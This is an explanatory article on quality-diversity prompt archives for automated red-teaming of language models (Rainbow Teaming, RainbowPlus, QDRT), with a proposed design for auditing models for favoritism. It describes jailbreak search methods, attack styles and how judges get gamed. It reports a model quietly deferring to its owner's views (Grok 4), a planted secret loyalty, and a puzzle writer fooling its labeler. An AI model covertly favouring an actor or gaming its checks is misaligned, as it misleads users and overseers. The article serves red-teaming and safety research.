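# Quality-Diversity Prompt Archives for Red-Teaming Language Models and Auditing Them for Favoritism

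## How a quality-diversity archive works and what an audit for favoritism needs

Quality-diversity search methods look for many good solutions of different kinds, whereas an ordinary optimizer looks for the single best one. They came out of evolutionary computation, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, and many of their early uses were in robotics. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. There the solutions are prompts, and a good prompt is one that makes the model misbehave. The search sorts the prompts it finds into a grid by features such as topic and attack style, so a developer can see which kinds of prompt work.

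The same method might also help find out whether a model favors particular people, companies, parties or states. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a grid of prompts built for that purpose. Such an audit is so far only a design that combines parts researchers have tested separately.

### Why a search for the strongest prompt keeps returning it

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures before other people do. A tester writes prompts meant to draw out behavior the developer doesn't want, such as giving instructions for a crime, and notes which ones succeed. People can do this by hand. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated version in which one language model (the attacker) writes the prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge,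 which is another model or a classifier, decides whether each answer is unsafe.

A common way to improve the attacker is reinforcement learning, which rewards each success and makes the rewarded prompts more likely. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) gives the usual objective. For a prompt y, the reward R(y) is the average toxicity score, between 0 and 1, of the target's responses to y. Training maximizes the average of R(y) over the prompts the attacker writes. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 and a quite different one scores 0.7. An attacker that writes only the first averages 0.9, while one that alternates between them averages 0.8. The objective therefore favors repetition, and attackers trained on it tend to end up writing one high-reward prompt over and over.

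In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much variety an attacker lost when it was rewarded only for success, against a defender that was also learning to refuse. Tava took attacks aimed at the same harmful request, converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between these lists. After 24 updates, the average distance in three separate runs was 63, 61 and 63 percent of the untrained attacker's. Over the same period, the share of first attempts that succeeded against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Variety did not fall right away, and in two of the runs it rose at first.

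Tava (2026) looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, and found that attacks closest to an earlier winner succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks closest to an earlier failure. The reward therefore reinforces staying close to what worked. The defender's learning does not seem to cause the loss of diversity, since the spread had fallen to about 50 percent after 12 updates against a defender that never changed, compared with 89 percent against one that kept learning. Tava made only one run per condition, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

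Rewarding the attacker for novelty does not guarantee diverse prompts. Among the examples in *Active Attacks* (2025), an attacker with a novelty bonus still converged on prompts from a single hazard category, whereas the paper's own method reached 6 of 11 categories. A developer who patches only the failure that the attacker keeps finding may leave the rest untouched.

### MAP-Elites step by step

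Quality-diversity search compares each prompt only with prompts of its own kind. A fitness function f(x) gives a prompt x a numerical score for how well it works. A descriptor function d(x) returns the features by which prompts should differ, such as topic and attack style. Each feature, called a descriptor, forms one axis of a grid called the archive. Each cell in the grid is one combination of descriptor values z, and the search looks for the prompt with d(x) = z that has the highest f(x). The best prompt found so far for a cell is its elite. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) stress in *Quality Diversity* that the method treats all regions of the grid as equally important, including those where even the best solution is poor.

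The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it with the example of a designer who wants the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applies it to prompts, using a grid of risk categories and attack styles. The basic version for prompts runs as follows.

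1. Start: generate a few random prompts, compute the fitness and descriptors of each, and put them in their cells. If two land in the same cell, keep the fitter one.
2. Pick a parent: choose a filled cell at random and take its elite.
3. Mutate: change the parent to make a new candidate. Mouret and Clune change it at random; for prompts, a language model usually does the rewriting.
4. Score: send the candidate to the target model and compute f(x) and d(x).
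5. Place: find the cell that matches the candidate's descriptors.
6. Keep the winner: if the cell is empty, or the candidate is fitter than the elite there, store the candidate and drop the old elite. Otherwise discard the candidate. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In this small example with invented numbers, a shop runs a chatbot that should never reveal a certain discount code. A prompt's fitness is the share of ten responses to it that reveal the code. The two descriptors are length (short or long) and style (a plain request or a story that the chatbot has to continue), which form a 2-by-2 grid of cells. The search starts with two prompts and runs for four iterations.

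| Iteration | Parent | Candidate's cell | Fitness | Result | Cells filled | Sum of elites' fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | short plain; short story | 0.2; 0.5 | store both | 2 of 4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | short plain (0.2) | long plain | 0.1 | cell empty, store | 3 of 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | short story (0.5) | short story | 0.7 | beats 0.5, replace | 3 of 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | short story (0.7) | short story | 0.6 | loses to 0.7, discard | 3 of 4 | 1.0 |
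| 4 | short story (0.7) | short plain | 0.4 | beats 0.2, replace | 3 of 4 | 1.2 |

The last two columns lead to the usual measures of an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a prompt, here 3/4, or 75 percent. The QD-Score is the sum of the fitness of all elites, with an empty cell counting as zero:

QD-Score = 0.4 (short plain) + 0.1 (long plain) + 0.7 (short story) + 0 (long story) = 1.2

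The most this grid could reach is 4, with a perfect prompt in every cell.

In iteration 3, the algorithm discarded a prompt with a fitness of 0.6 but kept one with a fitness of 0.1. A conventional search would do the opposite. If it ranked all six prompts by fitness and kept the top three, it would hold three short stories and no information about plain requests.

A second benefit, seen in iteration 4, is that progress in one cell can help another. The new elite for short plain requests descends from a story. Mouret and Clune saw the same thing in an experiment with small neural networks, where an elite's ancestors often came from many regions of the grid. In that experiment, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid than a conventional evolutionary algorithm and found a better single best solution. They described these data as preliminary.

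Coverage is best read alongside QD-Score, because a grid can be full of weak entries. In one of the maze-solving experiments by Pugh and colleagues, a MAP-Elites run filled all 1,024 cells but scored only about 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. Recent work such as *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) reports both measures, along with the fitness of the best solution.

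Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty either because no solution with those features exists or because the search failed to find one. An auditor cannot tell which from the archive alone. Low fitness is ambiguous in a similar way, since the chatbot in the example may be robust to long plain requests, or four iterations may have been too few. An auditor who wants to report that a model is safe in some region has to rule out the possibility that the search was inadequate.

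### What an audit for favoritism asks

An audit for favoritism tests whether a model treats one entity (a person, party, company or state) better than comparable ones, and in which situations. In ordinary red-teaming, a judge can label a single response unsafe, for example because it gives instructions for a crime. Detecting favoritism usually requires comparing responses about different entities, because a friendly summary of one senator's record may be accurate, and the model may be just as friendly about every other senator.

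Matched probes supply the comparison. They are prompts that are identical except for the entity they name. Take two invented bakeries:

- "Alder Bakery delivered a cake one day late and refunded half the price. Should the customer order there again?"
- "Birch Bakery delivered a cake one day late and refunded half the price. Should the customer order there again?"

Suppose an auditor sends each prompt 20 times and the model answers yes 18 times for Alder and 12 times for Birch. The rates are 0.9 and 0.6, a difference of 0.3. Both bakeries did the same thing, so nothing in the prompts justifies the difference. But comparing only two entities doesn't show which one the model treats unusually. If Cedar Bakery and Dogwood Bakery also get 12 yes answers, the model seems to favor Alder, but if they get 18, it seems to disfavor Birch. An audit therefore measures the preference gap, which compares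 one entity with a group of comparable ones. Some of the gap may also come from chance or accidents of wording, which the auditor has to measure separately.

Favoritism is harder to audit between real entities than between made-up bakeries. A model's training data includes a lot of text about any well-known politician, and if one candidate has a fraud conviction and the other doesn't, a different answer about whom to trust with a charity's accounts may be correct. The audit's result therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

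*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a write-up from a July 2026 hackathon, used matched probes to test a small model with a planted loyalty. The prompts described identical business and legal scenarios and changed only the company's name. The model recommended strict economic metrics and regulatory scrutiny for the comparison company, but excused market concentration and suggested public relations strategies for the favored one. Results from one model are limited evidence, but they show the kind of double standard that matched probes can expose.

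Some favoritism may be deliberate. A hidden loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call this actor the principal and give a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. A preference gap does not by itself establish a hidden loyalty, since lopsided training data could produce the same gap.

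### The Grok 4 episode

A case from July 2025 gives a practical reason to run such tests. Shortly after Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a political question. In the blog post *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on the first attempt. The prompt did not mention Musk. It asked whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. The model's visible reasoning showed that it searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched his posts on X, and then answered "Israel".

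The behavior was inconsistent, even for the same question. When another user sent essentially the same question, the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", the model ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Willison's examples seem to show that the model often consulted one person's views under some wordings, not that it did so systematically, as Kwon and colleagues describe.

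Willison also read the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation, and found nothing in it about Musk. Willison guessed that the model connected its maker, xAI, with Musk, the company's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on July 15. According to the company, when a user asked the model what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction to the system prompt that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

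If that account is right, nobody planted the behavior, and it was not a hidden loyalty. The behavior still gave one man's opinions special weight in answers to political questions, and a user who read only the one-word reply would not have known.

A sensible list of matched probes could also easily miss it. An auditor worried about Musk would probably write questions about him, then swap in the names of other executives. The revealing question named two sides of a war and no executive, and a slightly more formal phrasing of it produced a long survey of both sides. Favoritism can appear in situations that nobody thought to list, and a quality-diversity search is attractive here mainly because it can reach prompts that nobody wrote. But somebody still has to choose the axes. In a grid of topics and attack styles, "who do you support" and "who should one support" would probably share a cell,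 and the search would try the revealing version only if a mutation happened to produce it.

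## Rainbow Teaming: a grid of risk categories and attack styles

Rainbow Teaming was the first system to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. Samvelyan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, presented it at NeurIPS in 2024. It only needs to send prompts to the target model and read the responses, so both outside testers and the model's developer could run it. Later systems, including *T-MAP* (2026), which attacks AI agents that use tools, have kept its two kinds of axis, risk category and attack style.

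### The grid and the path of one candidate

The archive has two axes, risk category and attack style, with ten values each, which makes 100 cells. The risk category is the kind of harm the attacker wants: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, discrimination, fraud and scams, cybercrime and hacking, or terrorism. The attack style is the technique the attacker uses to get it: slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios, or uncommon dialects.

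The search needs no collection of existing attacks. A language model called the mutator writes some opening prompts for the risk categories and rewrites them in the various attack styles. At the start of each iteration, the system picks a parent prompt at random from the archive and draws a different cell for the new prompt to fill. In an example from Samvelyan and colleagues, the parent comes from the cell for criminal planning and role play, and the new prompt should fill the cell for fraud and misspellings.

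The mutator, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rewrites the parent once per axis. It first turns the request into one about fraud, then adds the misspellings. A filter discards the result if it is too similar to the parent. Otherwise, the target model answers it.

The judge, also a Llama 2 70B model, then compares the response to the new prompt with the response to the elite that currently holds the cell. It picks the more harmful response without access to either prompt. Language models that compare two texts often favor one because of its position, so the system repeats the comparison several times with the responses in both orders and takes a majority vote. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the elite.

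Each iteration takes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, so a run of 2,000 iterations makes 14,000 calls. Each call handles a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run tries at least 32,000 candidates, or 320 per cell. A run typically took about two days on Meta's cluster.

### Choosing the cell before writing the prompt

Unlike basic MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming picks the cell before it writes the prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that this removes the need for a classifier, which would sometimes put prompts in the wrong cell. Choosing the cell first also counteracts the mutator model's biases, since without a target cell the model might never write anything in an uncommon dialect.

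Their remaining reason is efficiency, because the search can aim at cells where the archive is weak. For this purpose the system gives each cell z a fitness F(z), the probability that the elite's response is unsafe according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier. This number has a narrower job than fitness has in basic MAP-Elites. It affects which cell the search tries next, but the judge alone decides which prompt keeps the cell. The chance of choosing cell z is

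P(z) ∝ e^(−F(z)/t)

where t is a setting called the temperature. (The published pseudocode has no minus sign, but the text and the comment on that line both describe a bias toward low fitness, so this is presumably a slip.) The safety experiments used t = 0.1. At that setting, a cell with a fitness of 0.2 is about 1,100 times as likely to come up as one with a fitness of 0.9.

This rule strongly favors low-scoring cells. If 99 cells had scores of 0.9 and one had a score of 0.1, that one cell would get about 97 percent of the new candidates. This helps if the cell is merely difficult, but wastes those candidates if no prompt can succeed there.

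Choosing the cell in advance also means that the search never checks whether a prompt belongs there. If the mutator ignores the instruction to use slang, the prompt still competes for the slang cell. In the evaluation afterwards, Llama Guard counts a response as a success only if it violates the cell's own risk category. By that standard, 95 percent of the prompts against the smallest Llama 2 model succeeded, so the risk labels seem mostly right, but the evaluation doesn't check the style labels.

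Measuring the cell can also go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, which fills an archive with programming puzzles sorted by the skills they require. One model writes the puzzles and another labels them. In an experiment that began with only three puzzles, the writer started to put comments listing advanced skills above simple, unrelated code, and the labeler copied the lists. Most of the cells filled up with puzzles that had little to do with their labels. The developers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeler. Some later red-teaming systems have nonetheless gone back to measuring the cell, including the one in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

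### Why the judge compares responses

The first version of Rainbow Teaming scored each response separately. As Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues, the team used a classifier's probability of "unsafe" as the fitness and kept whichever prompt scored higher. The search found prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began labeling safe responses unsafe, so the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

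Samvelyan and colleagues later compared scoring and judging in an experiment on Llama 2-chat 7B. The version that kept whichever prompt had the higher Llama Guard score did better than the version with a judge according to Llama Guard, but worse according to GPT-4, which was not used in the search. It also made few further changes to the archive once the scores approached their maximum of 1, while the version with a judge kept replacing prompts.

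The two findings match the reasons Rainbow Teaming gives for preferring comparison. It cites earlier research in which language models agreed with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one, and it predicts that this will matter most in a search, which will exploit any weakness in the grader. It also notes that scores have a maximum, so once the elite and the candidate both score 1, the scores no longer show which is more harmful.

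Using a judge may also make scoring mistakes easier to correct. If a classifier wrongly gives a harmless response 0.99, that response keeps its cell until another scores higher. A judge compares the response with each new candidate, and it must win every time to keep its cell, so there are more chances to correct the mistake.

Later research on judges gives mixed support. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge that could give any score from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of pairs tied. Having the same model pick the better of two responses recovered much of the lost information. This supports the point about ceilings, since scores can stop distinguishing between responses well before they reach the maximum.

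However, the evidence suggests that pairwise comparison is easier to game than absolute scoring. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features to responses that a judge likes but that have nothing to do with quality. These features reversed about 35 percent of pairwise preferences, compared with 9 percent of absolute scores. The equivalent in red-teaming might be a response that sounds alarming but contains nothing useful to a criminal. Comparison therefore seems better supported as a way to break tied scores than as a defense against a search that games its judge. The published success rates are protected mainly because GPT-4, which the search never used, counted the successful attacks.

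Counting the continued replacements also overstates how much the prompts improve, because some replacements could be arbitrary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that models asked to choose between two answers still picked winners when their own scores for the two barely differed, and that the winner often changed when the question was repeated. The same could happen late in a run, when a cell's elite and its challenger may be equally harmful, though this does little damage to the archive.

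### Success rates on models from 2023 and 2024

In the main experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times against each of four small open models, for 2,000 iterations per run. GPT-4 classified about 92 percent of the final prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The rate was also at least 90 percent for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Far stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the rates don't show how a current model would do, but they are still useful for comparing versions of the method on the same target.

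To check the automatic counts, four of the authors labeled 100 responses without seeing the classifiers' labels. On average, two annotators agreed on 83 percent of the responses, an annotator and GPT-4 on 81 percent, and an annotator and Llama Guard on 78 percent. The attack success rate was 70 percent by the human labels, 66 percent by GPT-4's and 77 percent by Llama Guard's. This suggests that GPT-4's rates are probably about right and Llama Guard's a little high, though 100 responses is a small sample.

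The results depended heavily on the system prompt. The 92 percent rate for Llama 2-chat 7B was measured without one. The rate was 82 percent with a system prompt that asked the model to be helpful, and 51 percent with Llama 2's original system prompt, which stressed safety. Meta had already stopped recommending the original prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Anyone who publishes an archive should therefore say which system prompt the target had.

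### Stepping stones

A stepping stone is a stored solution that is the starting point for a better one elsewhere in the grid. Samvelyan and colleagues expected these to matter in red-teaming because a prompt that gets a model to help plan a crime may need only small changes to get it to help with hacking. They tested this by disabling parts of the system.

- The "No Stepping Stones" version never shows the mutator a parent. It writes every candidate from scratch for the chosen risk category and then applies the attack style.
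- The "Same Cell Mutations" version does start from stored prompts, but each new prompt competes only for its parent's cell, so the search in effect becomes 100 separate searches.

The full system had a higher success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B than either. "Same Cell Mutations" is the more informative comparison because it can also improve its prompts over time, and differs from the full system only in that it cannot carry ideas from one cell to another. T-MAP's experiments on agents support this finding, since attack methods that learned only from their own earlier attempts or from a single cell rarely succeeded.

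The idea came from an earlier system called MADRID, which Samvelyan (2024) describes in the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. MADRID looked for mistakes in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. It divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and searched each for situations in which a weaker program would do better than TiZero. The search showed that TiZero, after 45 days of training, played poorly near the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly and sometimes scored own goals. A version that kept the grid but generated each situation from scratch did about as well as MADRID early on, then fell behind. Building on earlier situations seems to matter more as a search goes on, presumably because the easy discoveries run out.

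### How one prompt can fill many cells

The similarity filter compares each new prompt with its parent using BLEU, a measure from machine translation of how many short word sequences two texts share. A score of 0 means they share none, and 1 means they are identical. The filter discards any new prompt that scores 0.6 or more, which removes about 24 percent of the mutator's output.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search with and without the filter and measured the variety of the resulting archives. On every measure in the table except the success rate, a lower number means more variety.

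| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (GPT-4) | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Self-BLEU uses BLEU to compare each prompt in a collection with others in it. The compression ratio measures how much an ordinary file compressor shrinks the collection. The filtered archive shrank to about a third of its size and the unfiltered one to about a sixth, because the unfiltered prompts repeated each other more.

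So the archive with the better success rate was less varied, because the categories overlap. A story set in the past and told in dialect fits role play, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects equally well. If the search finds one very strong story of this kind, then without the filter the mutator can change a few words and submit it for other cells. The judge compares only the responses, so it doesn't penalize near-copies, and they replace weaker but more distinctive prompts.

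Coverage cannot reveal this problem, because all 100 cells hold a prompt either way. The QD-Score would probably rise, since the copies are stronger than the prompts they replace. A developer who saw a full grid with a 99 percent success rate might conclude that the model had about a hundred different weaknesses, when it might have only a handful. T-MAP says of its own grid that coverage "is not a definitive measure of true diversity". Samvelyan and colleagues see some use in the repetition, since a prompt that works in every category reveals a general weakness, but a developer still needs to know that it is a single weakness.

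The filter is also fairly crude. It compares a prompt only with its parent, so prompts in distant cells can still be near-copies if they descend from the same ancestor by different routes. BLEU measures wording, so a prompt that thoroughly paraphrases its parent passes even if it uses the same trick. *RainbowPlus* (2025), which keeps several prompts per cell instead of one, uses the same 0.6 threshold.

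### Prompts that work on other models

A prompt that works on one model may exploit a weakness specific to that model or one that many models share. To find out which, Samvelyan and colleagues tested the finished archives for each of the four main targets on the other three and on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI. They sent each prompt four times and counted it as successful if Llama Guard classified any of the four responses as unsafe. Each row below shows results for the archives built against one model.

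| Archives built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts succeeded half as often on a new model as on their original target, though success rates on new models ranged from 1 to 93 percent. Prompts mostly transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way round, probably because simple attacks are enough to win a cell against Mistral but fail against Llama 2.

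Two archives with similar success rates on their own targets can perform very differently on other models. The Mistral and Llama 2 archives both succeeded about 95 percent of the time on their own targets, but the Mistral prompts almost never worked on Llama 2. An auditor who wants to compare several models should run a separate search on each, or at least try every archive on every model.

### Training on the archive

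An archive can also serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, for a total of 1,500 prompts. They set aside the 300 prompts from three archives for testing. They had Llama 2-chat 70B write safe refusals to the other 1,200, then trained the 7B model on these refusals.

GPT-4 judged 92 percent of the test prompts successful before training and 0.3 percent afterwards. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, and a separate measure of helpfulness fell slightly. Rainbow Teaming attributes the drop in helpfulness to training only on adversarial prompts, and predicts that mixing in ordinary requests would prevent it.

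They then ran the whole search again on the retrained model, and 39 percent of the new prompts succeeded. The 300 test prompts came from the same search on the same original model as the training prompts, so they probably used many of the same tricks. The second search could look for tricks that the training had missed, so its 39 percent success rate is a better estimate of how vulnerable the retrained model would be to someone who keeps trying. That rate is still a large improvement on 92 percent, and Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and training to lower it more.

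Rainbow Teaming was one of the techniques Meta used to generate adversarial examples for safety training of its Llama 3 models, according to its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

### Archives of trivia questions and cyberattacks

Samvelyan and colleagues built two other kinds of archive to show that the method works for more than unsafe responses. One holds trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong. Its axes are topic (ten categories), question word (who, what, when or where) and length (ten bands).

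The 7B model and the larger Llama 2-chat 70B answer the same question, and a judge decides whether the question is factual and the larger model's answer is better. Comparing answers to two different questions would not work as it does for unsafe responses, because one question can be harder than the other. A question that meets both conditions enters the archive with a fitness of 1. Any other question enters only if its cell is empty, with a fitness of 0.1, so that it can serve as a stepping stone. In one success, the smaller model said the ship in *Moby-Dick* was the USS *Enterprise*.

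The search filled 97 percent of the cells, compared with 90 percent for a version that wrote every question from scratch. Its average fitness was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for that version. The difference in fitness matters more than the difference in coverage, because failed questions also count toward coverage. If the average is over filled cells, about 90 percent of them held a question that the smaller model got wrong, compared with about 77 percent for the from-scratch version. Most of the cells that the from-scratch version left empty were for short questions.

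Like matched probes, this archive relies on comparing two answers, but the answers come from two models rather than from two versions of a question.

The other archive holds requests for help with cyberattacks. Its axes are ten tactics from a standard catalog by the research organization MITRE and ten bands of prompt length. The automatic judge rated all 100 prompts as successful against each of the four target models. Human experts checked one run per model and confirmed 94 and 92 percent of the successes for the two smaller models and 80 percent for each of the two larger ones.

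The search chose its prompts using the same automatic procedure, so its perfect score may partly reflect prompts that suited the judge. Up to a fifth of the archive did not deserve that score. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better automatic evaluation for cybersecurity. An auditor could also have people check a sample from any finished archive, since the archive's own scores don't reveal such errors.

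### When the tester wants one specific behavior

The search was much less successful at eliciting particular behaviors. JailbreakBench is a public list of 100 harmful behaviors, each a specific request rather than a broad category. Samvelyan and colleagues generated ten prompts for each behavior and again tried every prompt four times. Of the 1,000 prompts, Llama Guard classified 66 as successful, covering 41 behaviors. JailbreakBench's own classifier classified only 8 as successful, covering 7 behaviors.

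This was still better than PAIR, an earlier method that refines prompts toward one stated goal at a time. With the same mutator and 2,000 prompts, PAIR had 14 successes according to Llama Guard and 1 according to the benchmark's classifier. But Rainbow Teaming's success rate here was below 7 percent, compared with 92 percent in the main experiment. Part of the gap is probably because the main experiment counts any unsafe response in the right category, so the search can move toward the responses that are easiest to elicit.

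The paper lists this as a limitation and gives a fake news article about a specific public figure as an example of a behavior the method would be unlikely to reach. This is a serious obstacle to auditing for favoritism, because nothing would direct the search toward any particular entity if risk categories and attack styles were the only axes.

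## QDRT and RainbowPlus: measured cells and trained attackers

Rainbow Teaming discards every prompt that loses the competition for its cell, even a good one, and the model that writes the prompts never improves. *RainbowPlus* keeps the good prompts that Rainbow Teaming would discard. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT), which Wang and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, trains the models that write the prompts and uses a judge's labels to assign each prompt to a cell.

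### Keeping every prompt that scores well

In each iteration, RainbowPlus picks a parent from all the stored prompts and a cell at random. The mutator then writes a batch of candidates for that cell, 20 in the main comparison. After the target model answers, a judge gives each candidate a fitness, the probability that the response is unsafe. RainbowPlus adds every candidate with a fitness above 0.6 to the cell and never removes it.

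Comparing responses in pairs, as Rainbow Teaming does, would be slow with so many stored prompts. If each of 100 cells starts with one prompt and gains 100 more, comparing each new prompt with every prompt already in its cell takes 100 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 505,000 comparisons, whereas scoring each new prompt once takes 10,000 evaluations. Rainbow Teaming doesn't need that many comparisons because it stores only one prompt per cell. In practice, RainbowPlus was faster on two of four targets (for example, 4.8 hours versus 8.8 on Qwen2.5 7B) and slower on the other two (for example, 6.6 hours versus 2.5 on Ministral 8B).

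The comparison between RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming ran for 1,000 iterations on each target, starting from six sets of harmful questions. To make the comparison fair, one version of RainbowPlus reported only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. On Ministral 8B, this version's attack success rate was 96 to 97 percent, depending on the starting set, while Rainbow Teaming's was 54 to 64 percent. On Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 66 to 91 percent for this version and 3 to 14 percent for Rainbow Teaming.

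Much of this margin may come from the number of attempts. *RainbowPlus* describes Rainbow Teaming as writing one candidate per iteration. If the baseline ran that way, it had about 10 attempts per cell, compared with up to 200 for RainbowPlus and at least 320 in Rainbow Teaming's original experiments. Also, the classifier that counted successes was a larger version of the Llama Guard model that scored candidates during the search, so both may have misjudged the same prompts.

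RainbowPlus ended with about 6,400 to 10,400 unique prompts per target, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. This difference comes mostly from the storage rule, since Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt in each of its 100 cells. Diversity, measured as one minus Self-BLEU, was about the same for both systems on three targets (0.83 to 0.85) and lower for RainbowPlus on Gemma (0.79 against 0.85). Because the measure takes a lot of computation, these figures cover only the best prompt in each cell. They don't show whether the thousands of other prompts are distinct attacks or small variations on a few.

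RainbowPlus also did well on HarmBench, a list of 400 specific harmful requests. Its attack success rate averaged 81 percent across 12 models, compared with 77 percent for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of nine rival methods. But on GPT-4.1 Nano, one of only two commercial models in the test, RainbowPlus succeeded 6 percent of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo 20.5 percent.

Two other variants of Rainbow Teaming appeared in 2024. Ruby Teaming adds a memory of earlier successful attacks as a third axis. Ferret ranks candidates by a score of how effective they are.

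### Four attackers that share a grid

All of these systems use a frozen model as the mutator. *Stable-GFlowNet* argues that archive methods struggle to find highly harmful attacks because they depend on how well that model follows instructions. QDRT avoids this limit by training its attackers with reinforcement learning.

QDRT's grid has 154 cells. One axis lists the 14 risk categories of the Llama Guard 3 classifier, such as violent crimes, privacy and defamation. None of them covers favoritism. The other axis lists Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles plus "straightforward request", a label the judge can give to prompts that use no trick.

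The attackers are four copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Training works as follows.

1. Fine-tune: label a set of existing attack prompts by category and style, and train the attacker to write each prompt when asked for its cell.
2. Divide the styles: give each attacker two or three of the 11 styles at random, along with all 14 risk categories.
3. Write: each attacker draws one of its cells and writes a prompt for it, which the target model answers.
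4. Score: the judges estimate the prompt's category, its style and the harmfulness of the response.
5. Update: adjust the attacker to favor prompts with higher rewards.
6. Reassign: every 400 steps, the attackers take turns receiving whichever unassigned style each writes most often.

The styles are divided and the categories shared because a style that works for one risk category usually transfers easily to others.

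### What the reward prevents

For a requested risk category c and style s, the reward for a prompt x is

r(c, s, x) = average over responses y of P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × h(x, y)

P(c | x, y) is the probability that the prompt and its response belong to category c, P(s | x) is the probability that the prompt uses style s, and h(x, y) is the harm score, which is Llama Guard's probability that the response is unsafe. Suppose the requested cell is fraud in slang. These invented candidates show how the reward works:

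| Candidate | P(fraud) | P(slang) | Harm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud in slang, usually works | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Hacking in slang, works better | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Fraud as role play, works better | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Fraud in slang, target refuses | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

An attacker rewarded only for harm would learn to write prompts like the hacking and role-play ones. The category factor stops it from switching to whichever harm is easiest to elicit, and the style factor stops it from using the same style everywhere. The harm factor stops it from writing prompts that match the category and style but don't elicit harm. Multiplying the three factors matters because averaging them would still give the refused prompt 0.62.

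This formula doesn't penalize an attacker for repeating the same prompt in one cell. The training method, a GFlowNet, gives some protection because it is meant to make the attacker write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If only two prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, the attacker would ideally write them 56 and 44 percent of the time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would converge on the one with the higher reward. However, *Stable-GFlowNet* notes that in practice GFlowNets can also collapse onto a few prompts, especially when the reward is noisy.

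QDRT also keeps a separate replay buffer for each cell. A replay buffer stores past attacks so that an attacker can learn from them again, which happens in about half of QDRT's training steps. The usual design is a single pool that rejects near-copies and, when full, drops the prompt with the lowest harm score. Prompts from difficult cells tend to score low, so they are the most likely to be dropped. In QDRT, a new prompt can replace only a weaker one from the same cell.

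### Gains over other trained attackers

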